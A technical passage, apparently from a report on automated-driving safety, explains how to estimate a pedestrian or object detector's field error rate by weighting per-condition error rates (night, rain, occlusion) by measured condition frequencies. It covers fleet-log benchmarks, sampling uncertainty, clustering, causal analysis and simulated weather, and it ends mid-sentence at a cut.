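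de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, used more controlled recordings. Twenty experienced drivers took turns in one car, equipped with three radars and a camera, and repeatedly drove a prescribed 50 km route that included urban roads, rural roads and highways. The researchers tagged what each vehicle was doing, with a start and an end time, and then searched for combinations of tags. For example, "leading vehicle" together with "braking" identified a braking vehicle ahead. In 63 hours they found 1,300 such cases (20.6 per hour), 297 cut-ins (4.71 per hour) and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle (4.62 per hour).

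Putze and colleagues object that exposure to such scenarios depends on the automated system, whereas these figures come from people following a prescribed route. The route fixed the mix of road types, which affects the rate because cut-ins are less likely on rural roads than on highways. De Gelder and colleagues concede much of this. They recorded only in daytime and good weather, and they say a substantially different ODD would need extra arguments. Analysts therefore cannot copy the rate of 4.71 cut-ins per hour into another system's safety analysis, but the same tag search would work on recordings from the intended service.

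The study also leaves out how often its triggering conditions occur. In the simulations, limited braking capacity, as on a slippery road, made the risk from a braking vehicle ahead about 50 times higher. The overall risk would rise by about half if that condition held in 1% of such cases, and would be nearly six times as high if it held in 10%. de Gelder and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated risk by the frequency of the triggering condition if the condition occurs independently of the scenario, but they admit that this independence is hard to justify. For instance, snow could affect both road friction and how often the vehicle ahead brakes.

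### Fleet logs

A company that already runs a fleet can count conditions in its own logs. The best-documented case is Waymo's driverless taxis. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) compared where and when the taxis drove with where and when people drive. It used 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024 from San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix.

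They wanted to know how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places and at the same times as the taxis. They divided driving into slices, such as map squares or times of day, and weighted the human crash rate in each slice by the taxis' mileage there. With *m* for the taxis' miles in slice *s* and λ for the human crash rate:

$$\text{Dynamic benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s\, \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

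This is the same calculation as the profile-weighted error, with human crash rates in place of the detector's conditional error rates.

Weighting by location, in map squares of about 1.27 square kilometres, raised human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the rate by 14% in Maricopa County and 21% in Los Angeles. For other levels of crash severity, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 47% increase.

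Chen and colleagues corrected for time of day in San Francisco only. In the table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the average for human drivers.

| Time | Share of human miles (2016) | Share of taxi miles | Relative rate of police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00–6:00 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 |
| 6:00–9:00 | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 |
| 9:00–15:30 | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 |
| 15:30–18:30 | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 |
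| 18:30–3:00 | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 |

The taxis did a much larger share of their driving in the evening and at night than people did. Weighting by time of day raised the human crash rate by 7% (the rounded figures in the table give nearly 8%). This correction is much smaller than the one for location because crash rates differ less between these broad periods than between neighbourhoods.

Most of the missing data concerned human driving. The public database of traffic volumes gives a daily average for each road but no breakdown by hour, so Chen and colleagues could not correct for place and time together. They made no correction for severe weather because no data existed on how much people drive in it. They also warn that coarse slices tend to hide part of the difference.

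*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combined place and time by using detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. It covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and adds Travis County, which includes Austin. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as the taxis would be involved in crashes at 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate of the overall human population. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., and the fleet drives proportionally four times as much overnight. That would put roughly 6% of the taxis' miles in the hours when human crash rates are highest.

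Waymo employees carried out both studies, and a higher human benchmark makes the company's safety record look better. A higher benchmark is plausible, though, for a taxi service with many customers late at night in city centres. Analysts outside the company may have much less detail to work with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates the fleet's mileage in four cities by interpolating between published milestones and splitting the total among the cities according to their past shares. The estimate is about 116 million miles, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million. Over that range, the reported crash rate varies from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles, even without separating night driving from day driving.

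### Occlusion

Weather records show how often it rains, and hours of darkness can be calculated, but no public body records how often a parked van hides a pedestrian from a car's camera. A general record would not suit every vehicle anyway, because a truck's camera can see over a parked car that blocks the view from a low windscreen, and a car in the outer lane has a different line of sight from one beside the kerb. The team therefore has to measure how often occlusion occurs from the logs of vehicles with a similar sensor position, driving on similar roads.

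One way to estimate how often pedestrians are hidden is to take a random sample of recorded encounters and trace each pedestrian back in time. If a woman steps out from behind a van, the recording shows where she emerged and where the van stood, so annotators can estimate how long it had hidden her. They then use the same rules as for the test data to sort the encounters into levels, such as less than half hidden and more than half hidden.

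The sample must not come from the detector's own output, which underrepresents conditions the detector handles badly. Suppose that heavily occluded pedestrians make up 10% of encounters, and that a weak detector never detects 40% of them but finds nearly everyone else. Heavily occluded pedestrians would then make up only about 6% of the pedestrians it detects. A second sensor with a different view, such as lidar on the roof, reduces the problem. Pedestrians who stay hidden from every sensor on the car will still be missing, and counting them takes a roadside camera or another vehicle.

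### Exposure catalogues and expert judgement

Car makers have long needed condition frequencies for the risk assessment in ISO 26262, which assigns each hazardous event a class for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure classes range from 0 ("incredible") to 4 ("high probability"). The German industry association VDA publishes a catalogue of driving situations and their exposure classes, VDA 702, so that companies don't each have to debate the same situations.

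Such a catalogue helps a team find situations it has overlooked and check whether its own figure is roughly right. But the classes are too broad to use in the weighted sum. When exposure is measured by duration, ISO 26262's guidance puts class 2 below 1% of operating time, class 3 between 1% and 10%, and class 4 above 10%. Night rain, at 3% of the invented fleet's driving time, would fall in class 3, and so would a condition three times as common. If the team knew only that night rain made up between 1% and 10% of encounters, and scaled the other cells to fit, its estimate of the field error rate could range from 0.48% to 0.80%.

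The broad classes suit their original purpose of deciding how strict the development process must be. De Gelder and colleagues explain that the three class numbers add up to a score that sets the integrity level from A to D, so an error of one in the exposure class usually shifts the level by one letter. The classes also rest on expert judgement. De Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and others that found low reliability in this kind of risk assessment, even when the same person repeated a rating.

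Experts are more useful when they adjust a measurement than when they supply a frequency from memory. For the Finnish estimate for smaller roads, for example, experts started from sensor data for main roads and judged only how the smaller roads differed. A team without a fleet could start from the measured share of a city's driving that happens in rain and ask the operators how that share would differ for a late-evening service. If the team writes down the starting figure and each adjustment, it can correct them separately once the first logs arrive.

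### How the system changes its own exposure

An accurate frequency for human drivers may still be wrong for an automated car, because the car's own decisions, such as preferring highways, affect what it encounters. A worked example in ISO 21448 derives a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour from a limit on harm, assuming that field data already supply the probability of being in a situation where the behaviour can cause harm. Putze and colleagues criticise this assumption and want every such probability to be validated separately, or at least a reason for treating it as independent of the system.

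A car's speed also affects how often it meets each condition. de Gelder and colleagues count an approach to a slower vehicle only if that vehicle is moving at no more than 90% of the car's speed. A van travelling at 88 km/h counts for a car at 100 km/h but not for one at 95 km/h. A cautious, slower automated car will therefore record fewer of these approaches than the human drivers did on the same road. It may also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, which would let more vehicles cut in.

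Operating restrictions can almost entirely prevent a system from encountering a condition. Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's taxis do not operate in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds. The fleet therefore encounters heavy rain less often than it occurs in the city. How much less often depends on how quickly the cars stop driving once the rain starts.

The service area also matters. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in and around the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the correction for location was at first below 1.0. It rose above 1.0 as the service spread to the busier north-east, then levelled off. In Arizona, the correction was 1.01 for an early fleet that served only the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix. A team that measured its operational profile during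 a suburban pilot would have had to measure it again for the city, and only monitoring after release can detect such a shift.

Before release, a team can reduce this problem by having human drivers follow the planner's routes during the hours when the service will run. It can also run the planner on a map with expected customer demand and add up the weather and traffic data along the simulated routes, though this simulation leaves out how other road users react to the car.

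### How precise the frequencies are

Condition frequencies from a sample have a sampling error, just as error rates do. Suppose that the field shares in the invented example come from 2,000 encounters: 1,240 by day in dry weather, 160 by day in rain, 500 on dry nights and 100 on rainy nights. If the encounters are independent, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial distribution to more than two outcomes. With *q* for a cell's estimated share and *n* for the number of encounters, the standard error is

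$$\text{SE}(q_c) = \sqrt{\frac{q_c\,(1 - q_c)}{n}}$$

For night rain this gives 0.49 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.0%.

The shares must add up to 100%, so an error in one cell forces an opposite error elsewhere. Four separate intervals don't show this. A Dirichlet distribution does, because each draw from it is a complete set of shares that adds up to one. The analyst begins with a small number *a* for every cell, which stands for what was known beforehand, and adds the observed counts:

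$$(q_1, \dots, q_K) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(n_1 + a, \dots, n_K + a)$$

With *a* equal to 1, the interval for night rain is 4.1% to 6.0%, almost the same as before. The team can draw thousands of sets of shares and compute the weighted sum for each.

The starting number matters more when there are many cells. Ten three-level conditions produce 59,049 cells, so a starting number of 1 per cell would outweigh the 2,000 real encounters almost thirty to one and push the estimated shares towards equality. A much smaller starting number avoids this. The estimated share of an empty cell also needs an upper limit, because a cell with a share of up to about 0.15% could plausibly have no examples among 2,000 independent encounters.

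These intervals assume that encounters are independent, and weather violates that assumption. If it is raining at 8 p.m., it is probably still raining at 9 p.m., so the second hour adds little information about how common rain is. Suppose the team recorded for 30 days, with 20 night encounters each evening, and all 100 encounters in night rain came from five wet evenings. The effective sample size for estimating how often it rains at night is then closer to 30 evenings than to 600 night encounters. Five wet evenings out of 30 give a 95% interval of about 6% to 35% for the share of wet evenings. Since 30% of encounters happen at night, night rain could make up 1.7% to 10.4% of all encounters. This interval is more than four times as wide as the one that treated encounters as independent, and it is still too narrow if wet evenings tend to follow one another.

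Traffic events can cluster too. de Gelder and colleagues tested whether the number of scenarios per hour followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if they occurred independently at a constant rate. The data contradicted this for all three kinds of scenario (p < 0.001). They suggest that the rate depends on factors such as the road, the driver and the time of day. Under the Poisson assumption, 297 cut-ins in 63 hours would give a 95% interval of roughly 4.2 to 5.3 per hour. If the rate varies as they suggest, the true uncertainty is larger, and larger still when the estimate is applied to another route.

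Published intervals may also leave out the uncertainty in the frequencies. Chen and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling individual crashes 1,000 times while keeping the mileage figures fixed. Their 90% interval for the time-of-day correction, 1.06 to 1.08, thus reflects chance variation in the number of crashes but not possible errors in the estimate of how people's driving in 2016 was spread over the day.

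A team can obtain a more realistic interval by resampling whole days or whole storms instead of single encounters. It can narrow the interval by recording on more days, since longer recordings of the same storm add little. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder (2022) proposes a measure of whether a dataset is large enough for continuous quantities, such as the speed of a braking vehicle. The measure estimates the expected difference between the distribution fitted to the data and the unknown true one. A low value indicates that the fitted distribution is close to the one the data came from, but that distribution may still differ from the one in the field if, for example, all the recordings were made in June.

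For weather, the team can often avoid waiting for more recordings by combining the ones it has with public weather records. Decades of these records give the frequency of rain at each hour and in each season far more precisely than 30 evenings of recordings can. The team then needs its recordings only to estimate how much the fleet drives at those hours and how many pedestrians it meets per hour in wet and dry weather. Occlusion has no comparable archive, so its frequency will usually remain less certain than that of rain.

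## Measuring the error rate within each condition

To compute the weighted sum, the team must also measure the conditional error rate for each cell on its test data. In the invented pedestrian-detector example, the rate for dry days comes from 8,000 encounters and the rate for night rain from only 100. Chance alone can make the night-rain rate wrong by a factor of two. Even a large cell can give a misleading rate if its test encounters differ from those the cars will meet on the road in the same conditions.

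### How many examples a cell needs

Suppose the detector had missed nobody in the 100 night-rain encounters. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in 100 independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. Having no misses would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 3%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* independent examples without an error is about 3/*n*. To show at the same confidence that the miss rate in night rain is below 1%, the team would need 299 encounters with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

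The detector missed four pedestrians in 100 encounters, which gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 9.9% for the miss rate. When errors are rare, the relative precision depends on the number of errors rather than the number of examples. The standard error is roughly the measured rate divided by the square root of the error count, so it is about 50% of the rate with four misses and 10% with 100. Collecting 100 misses would take about 2,500 encounters in night rain and 50,000 on dry days.

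### How the cells combine

Few teams need that much precision in every cell, because the cells contribute unequally to the uncertainty of the total. With *q* for a cell's share of field encounters, *p* for its error rate and *n* for its number of test encounters, the variance of the profile-weighted error is

$$\text{Var} = \sum_c q_c^2\, \frac{p_c\,(1 - p_c)}{n_c}$$

Survey statisticians use this formula for stratified samples, in which they sample each subgroup separately. It treats the field shares as exact and the test encounters as independent. For the invented detector, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.62% runs from about 0.36% to 0.88%.

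| Cell | Test encounters | Standard error of the cell's error rate (percentage points) | Share of the total variance | Encounters under Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 8,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 4,041 |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 0.24 | 2% | 901 |
| Night, dry | 900 | 0.33 | 39% | 3,629 |
| Night, rain | 100 | 1.96 | 54% | 1,429 |

Night rain makes up 1% of the test data but accounts for 54% of the variance of the estimated field error rate. Testing another 8,000 encounters on dry days would reduce the standard error only from 0.133 to 0.132 percentage points, while testing another 900 in night rain would reduce it to 0.096.

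The last column of the table divides the same 10,000 encounters by a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which minimises the variance of the total:

$$n_c = n\, \frac{q_c \sqrt{p_c\,(1 - p_c)}}{\sum_k q_k \sqrt{p_k\,(1 - p_k)}}$$

A cell gets more examples if it is common in the field or if its outcomes vary a lot. When errors are rare, outcomes vary more in cells with higher error rates. The new allocation nearly halves the standard error, to 0.07 percentage points, and narrows the interval to roughly 0.49% to 0.76%. If some conditions cost more to record, the team can also divide each cell's weight by the square root of its cost per encounter. For example, if each night-rain encounter cost four times as much, night rain would get half the weight.

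Neyman's rule requires the error rates that the test is supposed to measure, so the team first has to estimate them from a pilot or an earlier version of the detector. Rough estimates are enough. Dividing the encounters equally among the cells, or in proportion to the field shares, gives a standard error of 0.08 points, almost as good as the optimum. Most of the improvement comes from no longer devoting 80% of the effort to dry days.

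The variance formula breaks down for a cell without errors, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the formula treats the cell's error rate as perfectly known. If the detector had missed nobody in night rain, which would happen by luck 1.7% of the time at a true rate of 4%, the estimate would have dropped to 0.42% with no warning about that cell. The team should use the upper limit of 3% as a check. Multiplied by the cell's field share of 5%, it allows for up to another 0.15 points. (A cell without any test examples is a different problem, since the data then set no upper limit at all.)

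### Encounters from the same drive

The calculations so far assume that encounters are independent, but encounters from one drive share the same weather, street and windscreen. If the lens fogged up one evening, all four night-rain misses may come from that evening.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two encounters from the same drive are than two from different drives. It is 0 if the drive makes no difference and 1 if every encounter in a drive has the same outcome. With *m* encounters per drive, the effective sample size is

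$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,\rho}$$

If the 100 night-rain encounters came from ten drives of ten encounters each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 36 independent encounters. Observing no misses would then rule out only miss rates above about 8%, instead of 3%. With the four observed misses, the standard error of the total would rise from 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points, even if the other three cells had no clustering.

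Making those ten drives longer hardly helps, because the effective number of encounters can't exceed 10/0.2, or 50, however many the team records. One hundred drives with a single encounter each would have an effective number of 100. As with the condition frequencies, the team should add separate drives and resample whole drives to calculate its intervals. With only ten drives, even resampling gives rough intervals, because the correlation is hard to estimate.

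### Patel and Jung's test across conditions

Clustering can determine whether a dataset supports any conclusion. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, asked whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. They used lidar recordings of cars from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. On each dataset, they trained four copies of the PointPillars detection network from different random starting points and merged their outputs.

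Patel and Jung's target limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, averaged over frames. A detection is wrong if its box doesn't match a car that the annotators marked. The target doesn't limit missed cars, so the system can meet a strict limit by rejecting uncertain detections. Patel and Jung measured uncertainty by how much the four networks disagreed about the box's position and size, and by how low the networks' confidence was that a car was there. They used a statistical procedure called Learn then Test to set the highest acceptable uncertainty so that the target held with 95% probability. This guarantee covers only data distributed like the data used to set that threshold.

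They then applied the threshold unchanged in another condition, switching between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, each in both directions. They called the target "applicable" in the new condition if the 95% interval for the share of wrong detections lay entirely below the limit, "not applicable" if it lay entirely above, and "not determined" otherwise. Before computing any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus limits of 5% and 10% for exploration only. They repeated everything on five random divisions of the data.

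When each frame was counted as an independent example, 168 of 240 cases ended in a decision. At the 1% limit, the only transfer that failed on all five divisions was moving the threshold based on box disagreement from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector. Some changes of distance failed on one or three divisions. No change of weather failed at 1%, but at the exploratory 10% limit, moving into rain or to far objects failed on at least four divisions for at least one of the uncertainty measures.

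The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as having no wrong detections, so a system that rejects nearly everything meets the limit. Patel and Jung therefore want every such result to include the share of correct detections accepted, and they call for a second target on missed objects.

Patel and Jung also looked for the reasons behind the failures. On KITTI, 34% of near detections were wrong, compared with 76% of far ones, and the uncertainty measure separated correct detections from wrong ones less well at long range. The share of wrong detections rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain, but the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of this separation, did not fall (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain). A team that monitored only the area under the curve would have had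 no warning of the increase in errors. The rain and clear-weather recordings also differed in location and traffic, so Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the failures.

However, frames from one recording are not independent. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart, so consecutive frames show the same cars from nearly the same position. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead of frames, they reached a decision in only 5 of the 240 cases. All five were "applicable" results on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit, so they reached no decision, positive or negative, at any target limit.

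By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is within a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent examples to choose the threshold, even if none of them contains a false alarm. Testing the threshold takes at least 368 more, also with no false alarms, because the test uses a stricter error probability.

| Condition | Frames for choosing / testing | Sequences for choosing / testing |
|---|---|---|
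| Near objects, KITTI | 1,484 / 1,500 | up to 20 / 21 |
| Near objects, nuScenes | 2,207 / 2,209 | up to 68 / 67 |
| Rain, nuScenes | 392 / 414 | 9 to 12 / 9 to 12 |
| Minimum for a 1% limit | 299 / 368 | 299 / 368 |

In another run, they kept each sequence together when dividing the data but counted frames again, and the consistent failures reappeared. The failures had therefore disappeared because counting sequences gave a smaller count, not because of how they divided the data. Patel and Jung point out that even counting sequences may overstate the evidence, since several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive.

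The same minimum applies to misses. To claim a miss rate below 1% in night rain, the team with the hypothetical detector needs to record no misses in at least 299 independent drives, or in enough encounters per drive to reach an effective sample size of 299. Patel and Jung recommend computing this number before recording begins. They accept that oversampling a rare condition will distort the overall average, because otherwise there would be too few examples of that condition.

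If a team shows that the error rate is below 1% in every cell, the profile-weighted error is below 1% for any operational profile, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. This holds only if the examples within each cell resemble those in the field. The team also has to divide its permitted error probability among the cells, because with four separate 95% limits, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

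### Whether a cell's error rate carries over to the field

More data cannot correct the error rate of a cell whose mix of encounters differs from the field, as the earlier split of dry nights into lit streets and unlit roads showed. Miss rates other than those assumed there also fit the nine dry-night misses in the test data. For example, rates of 0.6% on lit streets and 2.6% on unlit roads average 1.0% when 20% of test encounters happen on unlit roads. If half of the field encounters happen on unlit roads, these rates give a dry-night rate of 1.6% and a total of 0.77%, slightly below the earlier 0.81%. The correction clearly raises the estimate, but the size of the increase depends on a handful of misses.

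Splitting the cell removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With these rates, the standard error of the total rises from 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, because the error rate for half of the field's dry-night encounters is now estimated from only 180 test encounters on unlit roads. The team can reduce the standard error by recording more encounters on those roads.

Condition labels often hide differences within a condition. Patel and Jung treated a nuScenes scene as rainy if its text description contained the word "rain". This label does not record how heavy the rain was or distinguish falling rain from a wet road, and some "clear" scenes may show roads still wet from earlier rain. An error rate for "rain" measured on these scenes may not apply in a city with heavier rain.

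A result may also fail to carry over to another dataset recorded with the same equipment. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a traffic-sign detector trained on the Zenseact dataset and then run on a Qualcomm dataset with the same sensor configuration. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.55 to 0.38. The paper attributes the drop to differences in the data. Training on Qualcomm recordings raised the score to 0.65.

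Teams can look for problems by comparing the test and field recordings on attributes that the cells leave out, such as street lighting, distance to the pedestrian, speed and clothing.

### Triggering conditions as causes

Calling something a triggering condition means claiming that it causes errors, but a conditional error rate shows only that errors and the condition occur together. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) treats association and causation separately. Analysts first check whether a factor, such as occlusion or a slippery road, is associated with dangerous situations. They then draw a causal graph and use it to assess how much of the danger the factor produces and how much a countermeasure would remove.

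The mathematics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His do-operator stands for an intervention: *do*(night) means making it night while leaving everything else that does not depend on darkness as it was. Koopmann and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, explain how to estimate the result from ordinary driving data. If *S* is a set of factors that blocks every misleading connection between the condition *X* and the error, and that *X* does not itself influence, then

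$$P(\text{error} \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_s P(\text{error} \mid X = x, S = s)\, P(S = s)$$

This is another weighted sum, with different weights. In the invented example, the detector misses 1.5% of pedestrians at night in the field and 0.25% by day. Part of the gap arises because it rains in a sixth of night encounters and only about a ninth of daytime ones. Suppose rain is the only other condition whose frequency differs between night and day. It rains in 13% of all encounters, and if it rained in that share of both night and daytime encounters, the rates would be 1.39% and 0.25%. Darkness then accounts for about 1.14 of the 1.25 percentage points, and the extra rain at night accounts for the rest.

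The field estimate should use the uncorrected 1.5%, because nights in the field really are rainier. The causal figure is useful for engineering decisions, such as whether better headlights are worth the money. Causal graphs also help with the previous problem, since drawing one requires analysts to list what else affects the error and might differ between test and field.

Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, tried the approach in CARLA, a driving simulator. An automated car with a camera crossed a junction while a cyclist ignored its right of way. He ran 900 combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather, drawn uniformly from set ranges, and measured how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. A parked obstacle that hid the cyclist raised the required braking by 2.01 metres per second squared, or 82%. Low light raised it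 by 0.85 metres per second squared, or 28%, compared with high light.

These effects can rank conditions for further testing, but they are not error rates and do not belong in the weighted sum. Required braking also depends on the car's speed and the cyclist's path, and uniform draws do not reflect how often each combination occurs on real roads.

### Published error rates by night, rain and occlusion

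Published results can help a team decide which conditions to test, but they are poor substitutes for the team's own measurements. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five camera-based detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The table gives the share of people that two of the detectors missed.

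| Condition | People in the test images | Missed by YOLO11m | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 45% | 41% |
| Fog | 238 | 55% | 47% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 58% | 52% |
| Snow | 778 | 53% | 44% |
| Night | 829 | 64% | 61% |

Both detectors did worst at night. Their percentages are far higher than the invented detector's, partly because they count people in single images rather than whole encounters. The percentages also depend on how readily the detector reports a person. Faster R-CNN missed fewer people than YOLO11m, but on clear days about 65% of its reports of people were wrong, compared with 25% for YOLO11m. A conditional error rate is therefore meaningful only at the confidence setting that the car will use.

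The comparison between conditions has weaknesses too. The clear images come from one dataset, BDD100K, and all the others from another, ACDC, so the difference between clear and night scores may partly reflect differences in streets, cameras and labelling. Some conditions also contain few examples of a class. The night images contain 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, and a 95% interval for that success rate runs from about 8% to 45%, even if the trucks are treated as independent. Mahin and colleagues also summarise each detector's robustness by averaging its scores in fog, rain, snow and night equally, which corresponds to an operational profile in which all four conditions are equally common.

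Some components make more errors by day than at night. The traffic-sign detector missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night. Signs reflect headlights and laser light strongly, which may explain part of the difference. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91% by day and 99% at night. The night rate is higher because a flashing light stands out in the dark. A team that adjusts a component's error rate for night using a factor measured on another component could therefore adjust it in the wrong direction.

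Road type mattered more than weather for the traffic-sign detector. It missed 0.32% of signs in cities, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways, compared with 0.52% in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.72% in fog. The results are not broken down by road type together with weather or time of day, so a different mix of roads could partly explain the lower rate in rain. The unit used for weighting also matters. Weighting the three road rates by number of recorded sequences gives 0.64%, but the paper reports 0.49% overall, probably because a city sequence contains more signs. The detector missed no signs in 27 thunderstorm sequences, but by the rule of three it could still miss signs in up to about 10% of such sequences, and the paper warns against relying on these rare categories.

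A pedestrian detector's miss rate depends on which part of the body is hidden as well as how much. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared pedestrian detectors on people with different joints hidden. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate significantly, and hiding the lower body, as a parked car might, raised it most. Pedestrians seen from the side were also harder to detect than those facing towards or away from the camera. Two test sets with the same share of "half hidden" pedestrians could therefore give different error rates.

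Some evaluations leave out occluded objects. The traffic-sign paper suggests using occlusion labels to exclude signs whose defining features are hidden, so that a benchmark measures the model's performance rather than the signs' visibility. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing models, but a field error rate has to include those signs if the car needs to obey them. Automatic occlusion labels are also imprecise. The paper's best classifier recognised 92% of occluded signs as occluded, but correctly classified only 36% of the signs in the "75% hidden" class.

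Many studies report average precision instead of a miss rate. In *RADE-Net*'s (2026) comparison, the lidar detector Voxel-RCNN scores 81.8 in normal weather, 47.1 in rain and 37.2 in heavy snow, while the radar detector RTNH scores 49.9, 42.0 and 44.5. These figures show that bad weather degrades radar performance less, but converting them into misses per encounter requires the underlying detections. Ranking conditions by average precision can also mislead. *DinoRADE* (2026) finds that radar detectors score slightly better in bad weather than in normal weather, and attributes this to how the labelled objects are distributed across weather conditions and distances.

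### What simulated weather adds and distorts

Real fog and night rain are expensive to record, so many teams add them to existing images by computer. The main advantage is that a team can test the same pedestrian with and without rain, which removes differences in streets and traffic, and can produce as many examples as it likes. However, adding rain to 100 images from one drive still covers only the streets and traffic of that drive.

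An artificial condition may lack whatever makes the real one difficult. In Neurohr's simulation, heavy rain had almost no effect on the required braking (−0.03 metres per second squared), because the CARLA simulator did not model how rain affects the car. The result alone would have suggested that rain is not a triggering condition. Koopmann and colleagues accept results from simulators or test tracks as evidence about real traffic only if there is evidence that an intervention, such as adding rain, has the same effects there as in real traffic.

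A detector trained and tested on the same kinds of artificial weather may learn the peculiarities of the image generator, so its score could overstate how well it handles real rain. *UniDA3D* (2026), for example, trains detectors on images that include synthesised night, rain and haze, then tests them on nuScenes images altered to show the same kinds of conditions.

Severity levels within a condition need weights as well. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests a detector in simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight at five levels of severity each, and averages the five results equally. Light rain is much more common than a cloudburst in most places, so an equal average will usually overstate how difficult rain is in the field. A team can keep the five rain results separate and weight them using local rainfall records. The paper also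 uses a dataset with real fog, with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, which provides some check on the simulated fog.

The team in the hypothetical detector example could make a similar check by adding artificial rain to its dry-night recordings and comparing the miss rate on them with the 4% measured in real night rain. Agreement would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the real rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9%. A simulated rate outside that range would be a good reason not to use the simulator for this cell.

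## Multiplying frequencies by error rates and adding up

The team in the invented pedestrian-detector example now has a frequency and a conditional error rate for each of its four cells. Every encounter belongs to exactly one cell, so multiplying each cell's frequency by its error rate and adding the products gives the field error rate, apart from errors in the inputs. Many published methods start from less convenient inputs. Some add up overlapping conditions, and others multiply the frequencies of separate conditions to estimate how often they coincide. These shortcuts require less data, but they can make the estimate too high or too low, in one example below by a factor of more than forty.

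### The exact sum

Salay and colleagues apply the law of total probability to the hazardous pattern described earlier, in which a lidar detector misses a stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames of an approach. They use two cells, crowded scenes and all other scenes. To be cautious, they replace each measured share and miss rate with its 99% upper limit.

| Cell | Share of scenes: measured / upper limit | Frames with a miss: measured / upper limit | Probability of the hazardous pattern | Upper share × probability |
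|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 3.5% / 4.3% | 4.5% / 11.0% | 0.206% | 0.0089% |
| Not crowded | 96.5% / 97.3% | 5.2% / 6.7% | 0.00115% | 0.0011% |
| Total | | | | 0.0100% |

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, yet the detector missed a smaller share of frames in crowded scenes than elsewhere. The upper limit for crowded scenes is high because that cell contains only 67 frames, compared with 1,479 in the other. With measured values in place of upper limits, the total falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10 million, and crowded scenes contribute less than 1% of it. When a team adds up upper limits, the largest term may therefore come from the cell with the least data rather than the hardest condition. Here, recording more crowded scenes would probably lower the total more than improving the detector would.

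The frequency of a condition must refer to the same driving situation as the error rate. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat lighting as independent of whether the car is crossing an intersection, so a team could use the same frequency of darkness at intersections as elsewhere. Rain or snow that reduces visibility is probably more common when the road is slippery, so its frequency across all driving would be too low for an analysis of slippery roads.

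Each unit the team counts must also fall into only one cell. Patel and Jung point out that one frame can contain both near and far cars, so "near" and "far" work as cells for counting individual cars but not frames.

### Weighting uncertain estimates

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend the exact sum by attaching an uncertainty to every frequency and every error rate. They divide the ODD into situations, which are cells under another name, and describe each quantity in Subjective Logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that separates belief from lack of evidence. If a component succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, its expected success rate *E* and uncertainty *u* are

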